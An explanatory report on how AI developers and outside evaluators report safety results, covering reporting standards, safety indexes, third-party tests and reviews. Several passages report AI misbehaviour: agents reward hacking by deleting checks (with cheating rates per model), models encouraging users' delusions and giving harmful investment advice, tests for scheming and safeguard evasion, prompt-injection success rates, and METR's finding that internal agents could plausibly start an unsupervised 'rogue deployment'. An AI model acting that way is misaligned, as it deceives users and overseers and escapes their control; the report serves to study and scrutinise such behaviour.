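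Robinson, who had overseen the reports for 12 launches, wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thinks the problem lies deeper than specific rules or laws. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that AI companies need the redundancy of an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety.

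It would have been hard to discover any of this from the reports. A company can report its test results accurately and still be careless about what it doesn't test.

According to OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision on a release, overseen by the board. The company describes the evaluations in its system cards as "one part" of its decision-making. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that it planned to release Astra, it promised details of the safety tests in the system card at launch. Readers of a system card therefore learn the reasons for a decision the company has already made. If OpenAI published every rate and limit, readers could check the comparisons, but they still wouldn't know how much weight its leaders gave them.

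Outside evidence also reaches readers through the company. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI writes that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". It did so for its o1 model, but under that wording OpenAI decides what is relevant.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". He agreed that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company replied that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training. OpenAI also said it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had just done so with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it didn't say what test result would make it do so again.

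## Standards for what a safety report should contain

Researchers have proposed several standards since 2025 for which figures a safety report should contain. The most detailed one for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM ("a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports").

### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) introduced a standard for safety reports. Most of the eight researchers who wrote it worked at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, or GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and had five people grade two real reports using a late draft to see whether their grades agreed. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological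 weapons.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger each test concerns, the scores that would show the ability to be present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities |
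| Performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did on the test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for model graders. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

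A developer earns full marks for threat relevance only if it gives the range of scores that would count as evidence for or against the dangerous ability, explains that range, and says whether it chose the range before or after running the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory work, so a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. A higher score shows only that the model needs more testing.

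The developer also has to state what results would have changed its overall conclusion. In another invented example, a company tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold, such as novices doing at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help, or testers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. Anyone who later saw the results could check most of the rating by counting the conditions that were met. The company could still change its mind, but it would have to say so.

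A report earns half a point for a criterion if it includes the required minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of the further detail. For example, a margin of error with its confidence level earns half a point, and adding the number of runs makes it a full point. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, so a report that lacked only a forecast would fall short.

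The grades measure only how well a developer describes its tests, so a badly designed test could get full marks if it were described completely. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

A developer can leave out hazardous detail without losing marks if it confirms that it gave the detail to an independent organisation, such as a government AI institute, and includes that organisation's statement in the report. It can also black out parts of a sample question. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the name of the virus and the laboratory steps are blacked out, but readers still learn what kind of task it is, how long the answer was, and that the question is slightly harder than the test's median question.

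### Three reports graded against STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used the STREAM standard to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard, so they were less independent than outside graders. But they published their reasons for each grade and invited the companies' safety teams to object before settling on the results.

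OpenAI's report met at least the minimum on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades show what they chose to disclose without it.

The companies could have improved a lot by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' summary, at least one report met the minimum. On a test of virology lab troubleshooting, for example, Google gave a margin of error but no score for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no margin of error.

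None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what results would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

A test's format can change what its scores appear to mean. On the virology test, OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so OpenAI's readers would have seen no progress. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later. Still, a company with a threshold based on the easier format could have reported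 "no change" for a model that had clearly improved.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which it outperformed. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took the harder version of the test.

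Reed and colleagues recommended STREAM to developers as a checklist, but didn't report that any had adopted it. They also noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and encouraged the company to publish them. OpenAI has since printed them beside the biology scores in the GPT-6 Astra card, though not necessarily because of that suggestion.

McCaslin and colleagues' standard covers benchmarks, so a developer could meet every criterion and still have much of its testing fall outside it. Epoch AI estimated that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. The standard leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human participants because these need different criteria, although experiments with human participants often test the real danger more directly.

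### Google's weapons results against the six groups

The row on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the Google DeepMind card for Gemini 3.1 Pro names no tests, so it gives a STREAM grader almost nothing to assess. The earlier framework report on Gemini 3 Pro gives a grader much more.

| STREAM group | Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Gemini 3 Pro framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Attackers with low to medium resources | The same attackers, how Google chose its scenarios, and the limits of multiple-choice tests, but no score ranges or sample question |
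| Construction and grading | Nothing | Question formats and the names of some outside benchmarks, but not who graded the open-ended answers |
| Elicitation | Deep Think mode | Which versions Google tested, but not which safeguards were on |
| Performance | A description in words | A chart of multiple-choice scores, and descriptions in words for the other tests |
| Baseline | Nothing | Earlier Gemini models and information available on the web |
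| Interpretation | Level not reached, safeguards kept | The same, with findings from each kind of test, but not what would have changed the conclusion |

The Gemini 3.1 Pro model card might earn half a point for stating a conclusion and what Google does about it. Google refers readers to the framework report for details, but STREAM gives developers no credit for information in another document. The rule matters here because the card links to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, which came out three months earlier and can't contain the results behind the conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Google DeepMind says on its *Frontier safety* page that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarize them.

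In the framework report, Google DeepMind also summarizes outside tests. In the exercise on chemical and biological weapons, Gemini 3 Pro saved time for users with technical training but gave others little help, and sometimes made them do worse. In the tests on radiological and nuclear weapons, the evaluators rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four steps from "minimal" to "catastrophic". Readers learn much more from these findings than from "not reached". But Google attributes them to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one organisation or several did the work.

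The same report shows why a developer should say when it set a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for these weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and about as well on the virology test, yet Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Google had revised its framework between the two results, as it had for cyberattacks, and says the new version is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Someone who compared only the two verdicts would think the newer model was less dangerous. Benchmarks are only part of Google's evidence, but the verdicts may differ only because the newer model was judged against a different threshold.

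### Evaluation Cards

STREAM requires a developer to fill in a template or a critic to read each report closely. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who produce or rely on test results, and built a public tool that gathers published results into standard records. According to their abstract, the tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, on general abilities as well as safety.

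The tool attaches four signals to the results:

- Reproducibility: whether the record includes the basic settings someone would need to run the test again, such as the one that controls how random the answers are.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields about the benchmark contain information, including its purpose and known limitations.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and what risks the benchmark carries.
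- Comparability: whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between test set-ups or organisations.

Reuel and colleagues grouped results by model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and the developers supplied none. The median benchmark had information in 10.7% of the fields. No record linked to a pre-registration (a plan published before the test), which could have shown whether a developer chose its threshold before it saw the score.

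Readers can seldom check one organisation's result against another's, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Reuel and colleagues use the same 5% threshold for tests of every size. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two organisations that test it in the same way will get scores more than five points apart about 44% of the time.

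The gaps may also look larger than they are. The software works from databases and leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card.

The larger problem for threshold statements is that the tool collects scores. When a developer reports only a pass, the tool has no score to collect and so no missing settings to count. Google would add to the gaps in the database if it published its child-safety failure rate without describing the test, but it adds none by publishing only a pass. Reuel and colleagues also give no grades, because they want to make omissions visible, not enforce a standard.

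EvalCards, proposed by Ruchira Dhar and colleagues in November 2025, is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. Reuel and colleagues, who include Dhar, describe EvalCards as a partial framework for what to report. It has no format for data from individual test runs and no tool for monitoring published results.

### Guidance from industry and governments

Reed and colleagues suggest human expert performance as a natural rule-out threshold, citing a report on capability assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If a model does worse than experts on a relevant test, the developer has some reason to conclude that it can't replace them. McCaslin and colleagues draw on the Forum's advice about details that are too dangerous to publish.

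Government guidance covers parts of the process. Britain's AI Security Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released a public draft of its guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found nothing that covered the whole process in a form developers could easily use in a system card.

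### What the AI Safety Index rewards

Rankings can pressure companies that ignore voluntary standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew about, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades for the three domains closest to reporting safety results.

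| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
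| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

None of the ten indicators in the "Information sharing" domain rewards a company for publishing its failure rates. They include publishing the standing instructions given to models, signing voluntary codes, reporting incidents to governments, supporting safety laws, and answering the institute's own survey. A company could therefore get a high grade in this domain and still report every safety result as a pass.

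The other two domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks, come closer. For risk assessment, the experts consider which dangerous-capability evaluations a developer ran, how openly it described its elicitation, and whether outsiders checked the work. For safety frameworks, they consider whether a developer has turned its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds. The institute asks Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. It criticizes xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a release decision.

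The index hardly covers the content-safety results that developers report about themselves. The institute compares how models behave using outside benchmarks, such as Stanford University's HELM Safety. This sensibly avoids relying on companies' own tests, but it means that Google neither gains nor loses by withholding its launch thresholds.

The evidence sheets that the Future of Life Institute gives its experts have become more useful. In July 2025, the institute recorded that OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini had 31.5 pages, with 7 on safety evaluations and 16 on frontier risks. A company could do well on that measure by writing more. By November, the institute was recording that Anthropic had run its final tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, and that it had not tested for chemical risks. Readers can use both facts to judge what a pass covers.

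The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A high grade therefore depends on documents the company wrote, and companies with low grades are marked down partly for disclosing little.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, focuses on openness. It could add an indicator for threshold statements that counts how many of the passes in a system card come with a failure rate, a sample size and a limit.

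### Seven fields that would make a pass checkable

STREAM is too long to apply to a single line about child safety, and it was not written for content-safety evaluations. A developer could make a threshold statement checkable by giving seven pieces of information, most of which STREAM also requires. The figures in this example are invented.

| Field | Invented example | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
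| Metric | Share of written prompts that drew an answer forbidden by the child-safety policy, with one answer per prompt | What counted as a failure |
| Count | 9 flagged answers | The failure rate, together with the sample size |
| Sample size | 4,000 prompts, each making a different request | How much luck could have affected the result |
| Limit | 0.5%, or 20 flagged answers | The margin |
| Date the limit was set | 2 March 2026, seven weeks before testing, and unchanged since | Whether the developer could have fitted the limit to the score |
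| Safeguards | Product filters off, usual instructions on | Whether the result describes the model or the product |
| Grader error | Missed 40 of 200 forbidden answers and wrongly flagged 5 of 5,000 acceptable ones, as judged by human experts | How far the true failure rate may be from the reported one |

The developer could put all of this in a short paragraph without revealing any prompts. Readers could then work out that the model failed on 0.225% of the prompts, less than half the limit. If the prompts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.39%, still below the limit, so the model probably didn't pass by luck.

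Readers could also correct for the grader's errors. The grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable answers, so about four of the nine flags are probably mistakes. It also misses a fifth of forbidden answers, so it probably overlooked one. The corrected failure rate is about 0.16%, with an upper bound of 0.37%. If the grader had missed 60% of forbidden answers instead, the upper bound would be 0.73%, and readers could no longer be confident that the model was under the limit.

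The date the developer set the limit is the hardest field to verify, because the developer could claim an earlier one. It could avoid this suspicion by publishing the limit before testing or lodging it with an outside organisation, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for conclusions about risk.

Google's statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro "satisfied required launch thresholds" gives none of the seven. xAI came much closer in August 2025 with its limit on dishonesty. Public documents gave the metric, the score, the number of questions, the limit and its date, which was enough for readers to see that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the limit.

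To claim that a model is below a capability level, a developer would have to fill in the seven fields for each test and add the rule for combining the results. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. They ask only that a developer publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal substantially higher risk than it expects.

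## Tests and reviews by outsiders

A developer that supplied all seven fields would still be reporting on itself. Outsiders can fill different gaps in a threshold statement by running the same test on many companies' models, testing one model with more access than customers get, or reviewing the evidence behind a developer's conclusion.

| What outsiders do | What readers learn | What readers still don't know |
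|---|---|---|
| Run a common test on many models | A failure rate or grade they can compare across companies | The developer's own limit, and its result on its own test |
| Test one model with privileged access | What the model can do before release or without its safeguards | What the testers would have found with more time |
| Review the developer's evidence | Whether the evidence supports the developer's judgement | Anything the developer has redacted |

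### How AILuminate turns rates into grades

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, launched a common safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm, and keeps the official prompts secret. Software marks each answer as acceptable or violating. MLCommons then grades the chatbot by comparing its rate of violating answers with that of a reference system, which it built from the results of small, openly available models. The last column of the table shows what each grade would mean if the reference system had an invented rate of 2%.

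| Grade | Share of violating answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Like Google, MLCommons gives readers a verdict instead of a rate. But it publishes its grading rule and applies the same rule and test to every company. Two models graded "Good" have therefore met the same standard, which isn't true of two models that met their makers' launch thresholds. Readers who know the reference rate can also work out the range of rates a grade covers.

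The grades are coarse, though. With a reference rate of 2%, a model's failure rate could almost triple, from 1.1% to 2.9%, and the model would still be graded "Good". A grade can also change even if the model stays the same. If MLCommons adopted a reference system that failed on 1% of the prompts, a model that fails on 2% would drop from "Good" to "Fair". Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit. The other grades depend on how a model compares with the reference system, so a school still has to decide whether a "Good" model is safe enough for its pupils.

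### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the rates themselves. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website launched in late 2026, has 78 reports on individual models and results from 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan's researchers run the tests on new models and keep the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. For example, an AI agent told to fix a program until it passes a set of checks might delete the checks. Gray Swan gave 20 models 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The site's front page gives the results for the newest models, and Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, reports several others.

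| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash measures cheating, so it can't supply the content-safety failure rates missing from Google's card. But a business that wants to use the model as an agent can learn that it cheated in most of Gray Swan's test runs, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in about one run in 12. If the business sets its own limit at cheating in 5% of runs, it can use Claude Opus 5.5 and reject both Gemini models. Gray Swan's results don't show how much cheating Google would have tolerated.

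Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats rarely in all of them, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The small number of scenarios also makes the closer comparisons uncertain. If Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, its average would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and a different set of scenarios might have put it level with Grok 4.7. No plausible choice of scenarios would close the gap between either of them and Astra.

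Models rank differently on other tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting instructions hidden in material they process. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Argon, 2.5% against Carbon, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Nvidia also developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Gray Swan. A company that helps write a test knows what earns a high score and could train its own models accordingly. Nvidia came last on hidden instructions, which suggests that it gained no advantage there. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. Readers can't inspect the private test items for bias, but they can see that OpenAI's models lead on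 one test and Google's on another.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 157,308 of them, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the participants, about one in four, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. A failure rate per attempt therefore depends heavily on who is attacking, and a developer whose testers resembled the other three quarters would have reported no failures.

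### Google's pass and Common Sense Media's "High Risk"

Outsiders can also judge a product by standards its developer never meant to meet. In September 2025, Common Sense Media gave a "High Risk" rating to two versions of Gemini, one for children under 13 and one with protections for teenagers. Both appeared to be the adult version with some extra safety features, according to *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). The filters helped, but the products could still share unsuitable material about sex, drugs and alcohol, and they failed to recognise serious symptoms of mental illness. The reviewers also objected that Google treated children of all ages alike. They credited Google for a chatbot that clearly tells children it is a computer and not a friend.

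Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had satisfied its launch thresholds for child safety. Google and Common Sense Media assessed different models, but both verdicts could be true of the same one. Suppose Google sends a model 5,000 prompts that ask for sexual material about children or for help with grooming, and the model fails on 3, which is within Google's limit of 10. Testers from a family organisation then pose as 14-year-olds in 40 long conversations and gradually reveal signs of an eating disorder. In 15 of them, the chatbot misses the signs and keeps suggesting low-calorie recipes. Google's pass and the testers' verdict that the product is unsafe for teenagers would both be true, because suggesting recipes doesn't break a policy on sexual exploitation.

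Google tested whether the model produces material Google forbids, while Common Sense Media assessed whether a product suits the children who will use it, and a parent needs to know both. But the "High Risk" rating has some of the same faults as Google's pass. In its announcement, Common Sense Media gave its reasons but did not include the number of conversations, a failure rate, or the score at which a product becomes "High Risk".

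### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results at the same time in August. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, invented facts, or schemed against the people in charge of them. Info Data's *Primo problema dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), an Italian account of the exercise, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

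A developer is much less likely to have tuned its model to a competitor's private tests than to its own.

Neither company found severe misalignment, but both found behaviour they disliked. Every model except o3 tended to go along with the delusions of simulated users. The models mildly disagreed at first and suggested getting help, but when the user ignored this, they began to encourage the delusion. In another test, GPT-4.1 advised an elderly widow to buy investments that would earn high commissions and greatly increase her risk.

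Whether a model passes a test for invented facts can depend on the measure used. According to Techzine, the two Claude models refused up to 70% of questions they were unsure about, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Suppose a cautious model refuses 70 of 100 questions and invents answers to 6 of the other 30. Its error rate is 6% of all questions but 20% of those it answered. If its developer had set a limit of 10%, the model would pass on the first measure and fail on the second.

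These results cover six models, all of which the companies have long since replaced. By late September 2026, the companies hadn't agreed to repeat the exercise. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations over a legally binding agreement that would let each company test the other's commercial models but forbid it to keep the data. Because the agreement would cover models already on sale, a bad result would come too late to stop a launch. Competition also makes it awkward for the companies to work together. Shortly after the 2025 tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

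### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release, and the developer decides how long they get. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's abilities in biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio received four and had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

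A short test can reveal that a model has an ability, but testers who don't find the ability might have found it with more time. A short outside test is therefore weaker evidence for a developer's claim of "not reached" than it would be for "reached".

Other groups have the same problem. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and that he expects this to get worse. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under, though it can't get them more time. Because SecureBio disclosed its conditions, readers know to treat its findings on Astra as a minimum.

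Some evaluators have had access to models that the public can't use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. System cards would rarely cover this danger, because developers write them about models they are releasing.

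In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the kind of access its employees have. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from security companies. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs called it a real step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the researchers to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

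Krell is right about a general assurance that Anthropic is safe, but six people with an employee's access could easily check a single statement about a threshold. They could look up the limit, when the company set it, how many failures there were, and how many candidates failed before one passed.

### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it didn't

A reviewer can also examine the conclusions a developer draws from its results. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and published its findings in May. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the private material it received, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than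 two dozen questions.

METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating such things. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

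METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, a single answer can matter. Suppose 20 employees are asked whether the model could replace a researcher, 19 answer "no" and one leaves the question blank. Counting the blank as a "no" gives 0 "yes" answers out of 20, which is compatible with up to 14% of all staff thinking "yes". If the missing answer would have been "yes", that upper limit rises to 22%.

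METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Some of this evidence existed only because the model had been on the market for three months by May, so it couldn't have justified the release in February.

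A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of the review. An outsider's verdict can leave out as much as a developer's pass, and METR's review is useful because METR explained how it reached each part. METR also expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the updated review.

Anthropic doesn't get an outside review of every such report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, could have requested one for the August edition but had not by the time he wrote.

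### Eleven weeks of data and many redactions

METR's largest review at Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, a question that Anthropic's own thresholds depend on. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. The review was separate from the six researchers' work.

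The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier on a combined benchmark score, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't led to a sustained doubling of research speed. METR's estimate doesn't refute this, because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released and its interval contains values both above and below 2. But it makes it much harder to be confident that Anthropic is below its threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thinks the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed already.

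Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence before METR published. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's statement on the redactions. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than they should have to, so the report falls short of the "evidence transparency" Cotra has called for.

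Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an exact account of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. His argument is strong for research methods, but weaker for the more detailed estimates of speed that, according to Scripps News, the redactions also affected, because competitors can't learn a technique from a growth rate alone.

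### Who pays and who can say no

NPR found no common rules for how evaluators work with the companies they assess, or for what their reports must include. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses an offer of four days with a model may get no access at all. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

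Outside evaluators may also have financial conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small enough to depend on the companies they assess. Their staff may own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope for a job at one. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud.

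That comparison fits Accenture, a consulting firm, better than it fits METR. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so it profits when customers trust Anthropic's models. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. When NPR asked about it, Accenture referred NPR to the press releases and Anthropic didn't reply. Such conflicts matter more now that six companies have promised the White House to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

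METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free computing power to run them. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though it says it has autonomy over its research methods. Its published work supports that claim. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and, six months later, that Anthropic was speeding up while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. But readers can't see whether METR has ever softened its wording to keep its access, or which questions it chose not to ask.

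### Whether the tests are good enough

Even an evaluator with plenty of time and no conflict of interest would be limited by today's methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure that results mean much outside the specific settings testers used. Anka Reuel, who led the work on Evaluation Cards, said researchers haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well. Testing becomes less accurate as researchers move from a single model to an agent with tools and then to groups of agents, because each step adds new reasons for results to vary. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, fears that models are becoming so aware of their situation that developers are losing the ability to test them.

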